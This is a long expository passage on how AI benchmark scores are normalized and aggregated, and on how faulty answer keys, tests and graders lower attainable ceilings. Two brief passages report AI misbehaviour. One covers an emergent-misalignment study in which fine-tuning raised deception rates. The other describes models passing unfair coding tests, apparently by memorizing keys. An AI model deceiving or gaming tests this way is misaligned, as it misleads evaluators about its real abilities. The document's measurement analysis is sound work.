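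### Losses and weighted gains

Some students miss post-test questions that they got right on the pretest. Dellwo separates these losses from the gains, just as Xia and colleagues separate the tasks a coding agent newly solves from those it newly fails. In his calculus course, 14% of the answers that were right on the first test were wrong on the next. The class had started at about 59%, so these losses equaled 20% of its headroom. In a class that started at 76%, the same rate of forgetting would equal 44% of the headroom, because that class has more right answers to lose and less headroom.

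Some researchers therefore use normalized change, which divides a loss by the starting score instead of the headroom. A student who falls from 90% to 80% has a normalized change of −11%, compared with a normalized gain of −100%.

Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues, in *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach* (2026), evaluated the weighted gain score, another alternative to normalized gain, which their own group had developed for medical education. It multiplies the raw gain by the pretest score and divides by a constant, μ, usually set to 50. It therefore gives extra credit for a high starting score but does not measure how much room a student had to improve. The study compared it with gains from the Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates each student's ability from the number and difficulty of the questions answered correctly.

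The table applies these measures to three classes that each gain 15 points. It assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, a μ of 50 and, for the Rasch column, questions of equal difficulty.

| Scores | Normalized gain | Cohen's d | Weighted gain score | Rasch gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 17% | 1.0 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 40% to 55% | 25% | 1.0 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 70% to 85% | 50% | 1.0 | 21 | 0.89 |

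The weighted gain score ranks the first class last, but the Rasch model ranks it first. Even so, Aliyev and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two measures in data from 170 students and 0.92 in a simulation of 1,000. The simulation gave every student a 50% chance of getting each of nine questions right on both tests, so about four fifths of the scores fell between three and six. Most measures of gain agree near the middle of the scale, so the simulation is weak evidence about how the weighted score behaves for students who start very low or very high, where the choice of measure matters most.

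### A check for any headroom index

These studies of students cannot show whether measuring gains as a share of headroom makes them comparable across AI systems. They do suggest a test, which is to plot the share of headroom closed against the starting score and see whether a trend remains.

The comparison should apply one kind of improvement, such as a single training method, to systems with different starting scores. Otherwise, differences between methods can hide a trend or create one. Hake's 62 courses, for example, mixed two styles of teaching. If a trend appears, the next step is to look for it within groups of similar systems, as Coletta and Steinert did with student ability.

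Each system should have two separate starting test runs, one to place it on the plot and the other to calculate its gain. With a single run, a lucky starting score would move a system to the right on the plot and lower its gain, producing a downward trend from luck alone.

The check also needs a lot of data. The study of hints for image-reading models had only 17 pairings, so its correlation between starting accuracy and the share of errors removed is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to +0.32. An evaluator would need about 85 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

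## Combining headroom across many tasks

Hake averaged the scores of students who had all taken the same kind of test. An index of AI progress has to average across different tests, which may report percentages, game points or running times. The evaluator picks a floor and a ceiling for each task, uses them to normalize the scores, decides whether to limit extreme results, and then averages. Each decision changes the index, and some change which system ranks first.

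### Choosing the floor

Researchers who train AI agents on Atari video games usually set the floor at random play, because a point is not worth the same in every game. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists scores for one such agent. On Assault, random play earns 222 points, a human player 742 and the agent 29,091, for a human-normalized score of 55.6. On Asteroids, random play earns 719 points, a human player 47,389 and the agent 2,898, for a human-normalized score of 0.05. Both results depend on which human played.

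For agents that improve an existing program or model, the usual floor is the starting point. *AgentHPOBench* reports results with and without this floor. Without it, the score is the agent's result divided by the published result for the same task. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averages 79.5% on this measure, and random search, which tries settings blindly, averages 62.6%. With the starting configuration as the floor, the same runs average 0.407 and −0.034. Random search therefore appears to get most of the way to the published results on the first measure, but the second shows that it does slightly worse on average than the starting configuration.

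The two measures also rank some agents differently. Kimi-2.6 scores higher than Phi-4-14B on the measure without a floor (70.4% to 66.9%) but lower on the one with a floor (0.110 to 0.130). The floor may not explain all of this, since the second measure also limits extreme scores.

A third option for the floor is the score of the first system recorded on the benchmark. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) uses it for a chart of 12 benchmarks, from handwriting recognition to code generation, with data from 1998 to 2023. The chart sets the first system at −100 and human performance at 0. Charts like those in Stanford's AI Index put the human result at 100% instead. The simplest way to do this is to divide each score by the human score, which makes the floor a raw score of zero.

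The table runs one invented history through both styles. A benchmark's best score rises from 60 to 80, and humans score 90.

| Scale | First system's score | Position at 60 | Position at 80 | Rise on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system −100, human 0 | 50 | −75 | −25 | 50 |
| First system −100, human 0 | 20 | −43 | −14 | 29 |
| Human 100% | Not used | 67% | 89% | 22 |

In every row the newer system has closed two thirds of the gap to humans, yet the line on the chart rises by 50, 29 or 22. The line's steepness depends heavily on the first system's score, which partly reflects when researchers introduced the benchmark. If they introduce a test when systems are already fairly good at it, the range from the first system's score to the human score is short, so each later point of progress covers more of the chart.

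For a single benchmark, the share of headroom closed avoids this problem because the floor cancels, but the floor does not cancel when an evaluator averages several benchmarks. Suppose an index averages the benchmark above with another on which the best score stays halfway between the first system's score and the human score. If the first system scored 50 on the improving benchmark, the average remaining gap falls from 0.625 of the range to 0.375, so 40% of the gap has closed. If the first system scored 20, the average gap falls from 0.464 to 0.321, so 31% has closed. The floor affects the result because each benchmark is weighted in proportion to one divided by the distance between its floor and its ceiling.

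### Dividing by a small range

That weight becomes enormous when the floor and ceiling nearly meet, and recent studies handle the problem in different ways.

*RSI Arena* ran 16 capability benchmarks but kept only the 12 on which its ceiling, NVIDIA's finished model, scores more than 10 points above its floor, the untuned model. This rule prevents unstable ratios, but it can also exclude benchmarks on which models trained by AI agents did well. All ten of these models beat NVIDIA's finished model on one excluded benchmark, AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers.

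Requiring a gap of at least 10 points between the untuned model and NVIDIA's still allows extreme values. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, one agent's model scored 66.7 and NVIDIA's scored 21.7. The untuned model must have scored at most 11.7 for the benchmark to qualify, so the agent's model closed between 307% and 550% of the gap. That result alone would add about 26 points or more to a plain average over 12 benchmarks. *RSI Arena* uses the median instead, which is 45% for this model and 76% for the best model, trained by GPT-6 Astra.

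Another approach is to keep every task and publish the denominators. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior before and after training. Some were already common before training, so they divided each increase by the largest increase possible, which is one minus the original rate, and took the unweighted mean of the eight results.

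Dividing by headroom multiplies any increase in deception by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.3, because the models already behaved deceptively on 46% to 70% of the test items before training. For Gemma-4-31B, the adjusted increase in deception is 0.425, and none of the model's other seven adjusted increases exceeds 0.066. Deception accounts for roughly 70% of that model's total, although the raw increase was probably only 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues caution readers to interpret the deception results in light of the limited headroom, and they report the original rates and raw increases so that others can check the effect.

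### Clipping

Clipping means replacing any score beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose an agent's human-normalized scores on three games are 10, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 3.47, more than three times human level, even though the agent is far below human level on two of the three games. Clipping the scores at 1 lowers the mean to 0.47.

The average shortfall from human level is then 0.53. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, named this quantity the optimality gap:

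optimality gap = 1 − average of min(score, 1)

The optimality gap is the headroom to a human reference, averaged over tasks, with no credit for exceeding the reference. The 2018 Atari paper had already used a similar measure, the human gap, which caps the gap on each game at 1 when an agent does worse than random play. The optimality gap has no such cap, so a negative score on one game can raise the average further.

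Agarwal and colleagues recommended the optimality gap for cases where human level is the target and improvement beyond it matters little. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that it does not reflect progress above 1, so raising an agent's score on a game from 2 to 8 leaves the gap unchanged. This is a defect when ranking game-playing agents, many of which exceed human scores on some games, but it is harmless when measuring how far an agent falls short of people. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports both unclipped scores and scores clipped between 0 and 1.

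Without clipping, percentages of human level can be hard to interpret. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a system that plays Atari games on a physical computer through a camera and an emulated keyboard. An agent trained on this equipment reached about 49% of human level. Another agent, trained in simulation, lost 1160% relative to human level when the researchers moved it to the equipment. A loss can exceed 100% because an agent can start at many times the human score, and readers can't tell from the loss alone how well the agent played after the move.

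Clipping at the bottom matters just as much. Without the lower limit of −1 in *AgentHPOBench*, a score of −10 on one of the 30 tasks would reduce an agent's average by 0.33, which is most of the leading agent's 0.407. But the limit also makes it impossible to tell a result slightly below −1 from a complete failure. For example, GLM-5.1, Kimi-2.6 and GLM-4.7 average exactly −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks, so all three must be at the limit on both.

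### Mean, median and interquartile mean

An evaluator still has to combine the task scores into one number. The mean uses every score, but a few huge ones can dominate it. The median depends only on the middle score, so extreme values don't affect it, but an agent can also score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing it. The interquartile mean is a compromise that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

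Lim and colleagues provide a good set of scores for comparing these rules. Their benchmark, Atari 100k, gives an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 games. For each game, they averaged the human-normalized scores of four agents that were among the first to approach or pass a mean of 1. The results range from 6.35 on Boxing to 0.014 on Seaquest. The table shows the result of each rule when those 26 averages are treated as one agent's scores.

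| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 |
| Median | 0.67 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.64 |
| Mean with scores above 1 counted as 1 | 0.57 |
| Optimality gap | 0.43 |
| Games at or above human level | 10 of 26 |

The mean is the only row that supports a headline about passing human level. Boxing and Krull together contribute 0.45 to the mean, while the 13 lowest-scoring games together contribute 0.09.

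The choice of summary statistic can also change a ranking. When Agarwal and colleagues compared published agents on 55 Atari games, the order changed when they switched from the median to the interquartile mean, and again when they switched to the optimality gap. They concluded that newer agents tended to improve on average relative to humans but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were below human level. Two of the agents scored more than 50 times the human result on the game James Bond.

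Agarwal and colleagues argued for the interquartile mean partly on statistical grounds. Training an agent twice produces different scores, and most published results on Atari 100k came from three to five training runs. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times and repeatedly drew small samples from those runs. With the median, they needed about 100 runs to reliably detect a 10% improvement and about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement, while with the interquartile mean they needed far fewer. They also found that the median of a few runs is biased. For one algorithm, the medians from 5 runs and from 100 runs differed by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's average lead over a rival.

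Researchers still follow much of this advice. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the interquartile mean of human-normalized scores, using software that Agarwal and colleagues released. Lim and colleagues criticize the interquartile mean for discarding whole games rather than statistical flukes. An agent that fails completely on a quarter of the games therefore gets the same result as an otherwise identical agent whose scores on those games fall just below the middle half.

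Lim and colleagues split the 26 games into 13 where the four earlier agents did relatively well and 13 where they did badly. DIAMOND, the agent with the highest overall mean (1.46), had the lowest mean on the second group of all the agents they compared. Its mean on the first group was 21 times higher. They combine the two group means with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either group is low. With group means of 1 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 5.5 and the harmonic mean is 1.82. This makes weak games visible, but a single very high score can still dominate the mean within a group. The split also depends on how those four agents performed, so other agents could produce a different one.

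### Geometric and harmonic means

The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both are lower than the arithmetic mean when scores are uneven, and the harmonic mean is the lower of the two. The table compares an uneven system with an even one.

| Scores on three tasks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Median |
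|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first system scores higher on the arithmetic mean and the median, and the second scores higher on the other two. Both rankings are mathematically valid. An arithmetic mean lets a gain on one task make up for an equal loss on another, which suits tasks that can substitute for each other. A geometric mean suits cases where the system needs all of the skills. *VAHBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that produce long videos, uses a geometric mean because a video that follows its instructions but looks physically impossible is not a good video.

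Chen and colleagues also chose a geometric mean to combine the shares of headroom that a training method closed on three to five benchmarks, because they wanted to favor methods that improve every benchmark. If a method closes 60% of the headroom on four benchmarks and none on the fifth, its arithmetic mean is 48% but its geometric mean is zero. If a benchmark gets worse, its share is negative, but the overall score is still zero.

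A zero on this scale can therefore mean that a method almost works or that it does harm. This affects the comparison with human researchers, who tackled seven faults but found proposals that scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities for only four. Some proposals for the other three may have helped on most of the benchmarks, but we can't tell from the combined score.

Some evaluators replace zeros with a small positive number so that a single zero does not make the geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI, uses 0.000000001. The choice of number has a large effect on the result for any organization with a zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have a geometric mean of about 0.001 with this replacement, but 0.20 with 0.01.

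The harmonic mean is even more sensitive to low scores. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-fficiency, which tests whether agents can make software run faster. The benchmark takes a harmonic mean over 498 tasks and counts any score below 0.001 as 0.001. A task at that limit adds 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals, as much as 1,000 tasks with a score of 1. The ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent. A ranking that depends mainly on ten of 498 tasks is a poor summary of typical performance, although a benchmark may reasonably penalize code changes that make software slower.

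When systems are ranked by the geometric mean of their scores relative to the human ceiling, a dispute over one task's ceiling doesn't affect the ranking. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), on measuring computer performance, notes that dividing all results by a shared baseline leaves a ranking by geometric mean unchanged. Similarly, raising the ceiling on one task divides every system's score on that task by the same number, so every system's geometric mean shrinks by the same factor. With an arithmetic mean, raising the ceiling can change the ranking.

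Changing a task's ceiling can change which system has the higher arithmetic mean, but not which has the higher geometric mean. For example, system A is 40 points above the floor on one task and 10 on another, and system B is 20 and 25 points above. Each score is divided by the distance from floor to ceiling. If both ceilings are 50 points above the floor, the arithmetic mean is 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. If the second ceiling is only 30 points above the floor, it is 0.57 for A and 0.62 for B. B has the higher geometric mean in both cases. Changing a floor can change the geometric-mean ranking, because it changes the systems' scores by different proportions.

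An evaluator who cares about progress over time can instead remove the floor by taking the geometric mean of the remaining headroom. In the earlier example with two benchmarks, one gap shrinks to a third of its size and the other does not change. The geometric mean of 1/3 and 1 is 0.58, so by this measure 42% of the gap has closed, whether the first system scored 50 or 20. This works only while every system is below every ceiling. Once a system matches the human reference on one task, its remaining headroom there is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other tasks.

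### Weighting tasks or categories

Benchmarks often come in groups, such as mathematics, coding and safety. An evaluator can average all tasks directly, or average within each group and then average the groups. *AgentHPOBench* averages all tasks directly, so its seven time-series tasks count for more than its two graph-learning tasks. GLM-5.1 scores 0.080 this way, above the starting configurations. Averaging the seven category scores instead gives −0.063, below the starting configurations. Averaging by category raises the weight of the graph-learning tasks, where GLM-5.1 scored −1, from 7% to 14%.

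According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection AI uses the second method, averaging within categories such as instruction-following and safety before averaging across them. In a hypothetical index with four instruction-following tests and one safety test, the safety test would count for half of the result and each of the others for an eighth. This method keeps a category from gaining influence just because it has many tests, but it also makes the index depend heavily on any category with only one or two.

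### Moving anchors

Reflection AI normalizes each benchmark using two other models' scores. The lower reference is a model that the company aims to match or beat, and the upper reference is a stronger model that it currently targets. It does not clip normalized scores below 0 or above 1. The company replaced the upper reference with stronger models during Beam's development, and it warns that index values are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

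Suppose the lower reference scores 40 on a benchmark, the upper reference scores 60 and an early version of a model scores 55. The model's normalized score is 15/20, or 0.75. The developer then replaces the upper reference with a stronger one that scores 80, and a later version of the model scores 65. That version's normalized score is 25/40, or 0.63. A chart that joined the two normalized scores would show a decline, even though the model gained 10 points on the benchmark.

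Moving the target makes sense for a company that wants to keep up with competitors, since a target the model has already passed is of little use. To measure progress, the developer has to recalculate the earlier result with the new references. In the example, this changes the early version's score to 15/40, or 0.38, and makes the improvement to 0.63 visible again. Anyone can do this calculation if the raw scores are public.

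Reference scores contain some error even when the references are fixed. Reflection AI estimates the uncertainty of its index by resampling the test tasks 10,000 times but holds the reference scores constant. With reference scores of 40 and 60, a one-point error in the upper score would shift a result of 0.75 by almost 0.04.

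## When full marks cannot be reached

On many tests, no system could honestly earn 100%, because some answer keys are wrong, some questions have several defensible answers, and automatic tests and graders sometimes reject correct work. This weakens the case for using full marks as the ceiling, even though full marks never changes, unlike an anchor taken from another model's score.

### Calculating the attainable ceiling

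Let w be the share of a test's items that are faulty, and k the share of those on which a system gets the mark anyway. If the system answers a share a of the sound items correctly, its score is

s = (1 − w)a + wk

A perfect system answers every sound item correctly, so a = 1 and the attainable ceiling is

c = 1 − w(1 − k)

For a perfect system, k, the fraction of faulty questions marked correct, depends on the fault. It is 0 when the answer key is plainly wrong and about one half when a question has two defensible answers but the key accepts only one. If 4% of a test's questions have the first fault and 2% have the second, the ceiling is about 95%.

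In the hypothetical 200-question test described earlier, 6% of the answer keys were wrong, so the ceiling was 94%. A rise from 88% to 91% therefore closed half of the gap to the ceiling, not the quarter it would have closed if the ceiling were 100%.

This correction can also overstate a system's performance. Test questions often end up in training data, and a model that has memorized a wrong key gets a mark that a perfect system would lose. If the newer system has memorized half of the wrong keys, it gains 3 points from them, which is the entire rise from 88% to 91%. Its accuracy on the sound questions is still 88/94, or 93.6%, so it has not improved on them. A model that memorized every key would score 100%, six points above the attainable ceiling. The best remedy is to remove the faulty questions and report accuracy on the rest.

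### Estimating the ceiling from a sample

Few evaluators have the resources to check a whole test, so they usually ask experts to check a random sample. The experts need to decide only whether a correct answer would get the mark, not whether the item has any flaw, since a flaw such as a spelling mistake rarely lowers a perfect system's score.

Auditing a small sample of questions gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. If an audit of 300 questions finds that 6% are faulty, the 95% interval is about ±2.7 points, which puts the ceiling between 91.3% and 96.7%. A rise in score from 88% to 91% would then have closed between 35% and 91% of the gap to the ceiling. An audit of 1,000 questions with the same fault rate would narrow that range to between 40% and 66%.

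Checking only the items that a strong model failed takes less work. On a 1,000-question test, a model that scores 88% has 120 failures. If reviewers find that 60 of them come from faulty items, the other 60 failures leave the model 6 points of real headroom. This method misses marks that the model should not have received, and reviewers who look only at failures may be too ready to excuse them.

### What audits have found

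MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. More than 9% of the sampled questions had errors, but the researchers estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole test because the subjects with the most errors tend to have fewer questions. In virology, 57% of the questions had an error.

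An error rate of 6.49% puts MMLU's ceiling near 93.5%, or slightly higher if a perfect system could still answer some of the unclear questions. Leading models had passed 90% by early 2025, so they were at most 10 points below full marks and about 3.5 below the attainable ceiling. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues consider possible evidence of memorization.

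Humanity's Last Exam, which was meant to replace tests like MMLU, has 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a selection process that let wrong answer keys through. The organizers accepted only questions that leading models failed, and they did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong key almost always passes the model filter, because even a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

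Audits of the exam give different estimates of how many answers are wrong. Phan and colleagues had experts check 300 questions, let the question writers reply to objections, and estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own AI agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and that another 20% depended on interpretation.

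Much of the difference may come from how the auditors counted objections. Phan and colleagues say their rate rises from 18% to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the official answer and that the others had missed. But letting question writers defend their questions could also keep some bad ones from being flagged. Flagging on a single dissent lowers the ceiling for these subjects from about 82% to 75%, and FutureHouse's figure would put it near 70%.

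*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 multi-step physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. With so few questions, the true error rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. Its answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

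In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using expert reviews and repeated attempts by several AI models. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. These numbers overstate the effect on scores, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which graders ignore. Zhai and colleagues therefore also compared models' scores on the questions whose text or answer had changed. The table covers text-only questions, and its last column is calculated from the others.

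| Model | All questions, before repair | All questions, after repair | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions but 10 on the whole set, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the set. The other two models' gains imply the same share. All the models in the study scored between 8% and 20% on these questions before repair. If a perfect system scored the same on the faulty versions, it would score 76% to 79% on the original exam.

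After repair, the models did at least as well on the changed questions as on the unchanged ones. The selection process would produce this result if many of the faulty questions were fairly easy but had wrong answer keys. But AI models suggested some of the repairs, so the new answer keys may favor answers that models tend to give.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that a model that can use tools scored 74.2% on the exam, 26 points below full marks. Assuming Anthropic used the original questions, the score is about 10 points below the ceiling that Phan and colleagues' audit implies, and 2 to 5 points below the one calculated from Zhai and colleagues' results.

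Headroom can also include questions that a model declines to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 53% on the exam while refusing 9% of the questions. At that refusal rate, a model can't score above 91% without help from another model. Artificial Analysis lists 55.5% for a setup that falls back on the older Claude Opus 4.8.

### Automatic tests that reject working code

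On coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automatic tests that a program has to pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

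Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the headroom would have been less than 3 points instead of 19.

Models have since scored well above that ceiling. The website Agentpedia reports Anthropic's figure of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. At that score, the model failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers called extremely difficult or impossible. Memorization is one likely reason. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced an option the tests required but the task description didn't mention. A strong model might also guess some hidden requirements from the surrounding code, and the reviewers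 may have been too strict.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

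Some of these faults don't lower scores, because the tests are too lax and let incomplete solutions pass. The agents gave lax tests as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, the two counts are close, at 23% and 25%, which suggests a ceiling of about 76%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%. That is above the estimated ceiling, so the model must have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered unfair.

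### When faults outweigh mistakes

A few wrong answer keys often matter little for ranking systems with low scores, since every system faces the same ones. If no system gets marks on the faulty items, they slightly shrink the differences between systems but don't change the order. Even then, rankings on individual subjects can change a lot. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions in MMLU that Gema and colleagues checked, but first on the sound ones.

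The objection fails for headroom because the share of faulty items, w, stays fixed while the headroom, 1 − s, shrinks as the score s rises. If faulty items never earn a mark, they make up w / (1 − s) of the measured headroom. That is half of it when the score reaches 1 − 2w and all of it at 1 − w. The table applies this to the four tests, using w = 15.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, from Phan and colleagues' audit, and w = 24% for SWE-Bench Pro.

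| Test | Share of faulty items | Score at which faults are half of the headroom | Score at which they are all of it | High score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | 87% | 93.5% | Over 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.4% | 69% | 85% | 74.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% | 67% | 84% | 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 52% | 76% | 80.3% |

On all four tests, the top score is now high enough that faults in the test should account for most of the headroom, the gap between that score and 100%. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the best model scored 13.4%, and disputed questions made up about 18% of its headroom. At a score of 74.2%, they would make up 60%.

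On some other tests, models have come very close to full marks. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 means that at most 2.4% of the problems can have keys that reject correct answers, unless the model matched some wrong keys. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract a standard allowance for errors from every benchmark's maximum score. The ceiling is at least as high as any score that doesn't depend on memorized keys or lax tests, and only an audit can show how much higher it is.

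### Faulty graders

Many tests use an AI model to judge free-form answers, and its mistakes change the ceiling in the same way wrong answer keys do. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic graders that decide whether a source document supports a claim, comparing their verdicts with human labels in 11 datasets. The usual measure of such graders is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject.

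GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller MiniCheck-RoBERTa had the same balanced accuracy when grading TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of summaries. But GPT-4 Turbo understated the headroom (the share of unsupported claims) by 12.3 points, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa overstated it by 11.2. For whole summaries, which count as correct only if every claim is supported, GPT-4 Turbo's understatement grew to 18.3 points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's overstatement to 21.2.

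Two graders with the same balanced accuracy can misestimate a system's error rate in opposite directions if one is stricter than the other. Suppose 20% of a system's claims are bad. A lenient grader that accepts 95% of good claims and rejects 45% of bad ones would report an error rate of 13% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45%). A strict grader that accepts 80% of good claims and rejects 60% of bad ones would report 28%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70%.

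In this example, a perfect system would score 95% with the lenient grader and 80% with the strict one, so those are the attainable ceilings. A system whose claims were all bad would still score 55% and 40% respectively, so the floors are above zero. Measuring from the right floor to the right ceiling gives the system's true score of 80% with either grader. The lenient grader gives it 87%, which is 32 of the 40 points between 55% and 95%. The strict grader gives it 72%, which is 32 of the 40 points between 40% and 80%.

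This correction needs human labels from the same kind of data, because a grader's strictness varies from one dataset to another. It can also vary with the system under test. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the headroom of small models by 7.3 points and that of large ones by only 0.8. Switching from a small model to a large one would therefore appear to reduce errors by about 6.5 points more than it really did. Graders newer than GPT-4 Turbo are probably more accurate, but a grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still be stricter with one of them.

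### Tests with no maximum

Some tests have no answer key. A program can always run a little faster or a design cost a little less, so evaluators have to choose a ceiling. Cole and colleagues used several methods to set ceilings for the tasks in OWE-Bench.

The meaning of a 100% score depends on how the ceiling was set. For programs that run on graphics chips, Cole and colleagues estimated the fastest speed the hardware allows and set the ceiling 95% of the way there. On one task, sizing concrete buildings, the ceiling is a cost 0.37% below that of the best known design. If the starting design cost 10% more than the best known one, an agent that matched the best known design would score 10/10.37, or 96%. An agent that beat it by at least 0.37% would score 100%.

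Cole and colleagues have some evidence that their ceilings leave real room for improvement. On five tasks, two strong models gained 10 points when their working time doubled, but still finished 50 points below the ceilings. This does not prove that anyone can reach the ceilings, though on the aircraft design task one attempt out of 112 reached its ceiling.

Another approach is to set the ceiling above the best result so far. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks partly by how much headroom they have left. For tests without a maximum, it uses 1.25 times the best observed score, so the leading system always scores 80% and has 20 points of headroom.

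If the ceiling is set at 1.25 times the record, the leader is always 20% below the ceiling. A record of 1,000 points gives a ceiling of 1,250. When a new system scores 1,500, the ceiling rises to 1,875, and the old leader drops from 80% of the ceiling to 53%. The leader's headroom therefore can't be used to tell whether the field is approaching a limit. The size of the gap is also arbitrary, since a multiplier of 1.5 would have fixed it at 33%.

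Wrong answer keys can make a benchmark look better in this index. Zhu and colleagues rank Humanity's Last Exam first overall, partly because models have so much headroom on it. They calculate headroom as one minus the models' average score, weighted toward stronger models, which gives 0.62 for this exam. If models never earned a mark on 15.4% of the questions, the attainable headroom would be 0.47. Repairing the faulty questions would raise models' scores and so lower the exam's headroom rating.

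### Treating the best score as the ceiling

Another option is to use the best observed score as the ceiling, which avoids both audits and arbitrary margins. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study for the EvalEval Coalition, used this method to examine saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. With this ceiling, a benchmark can count as saturated even if its best scores are well short of 100%.

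Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

The index is 1 if the five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more). Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks did so.

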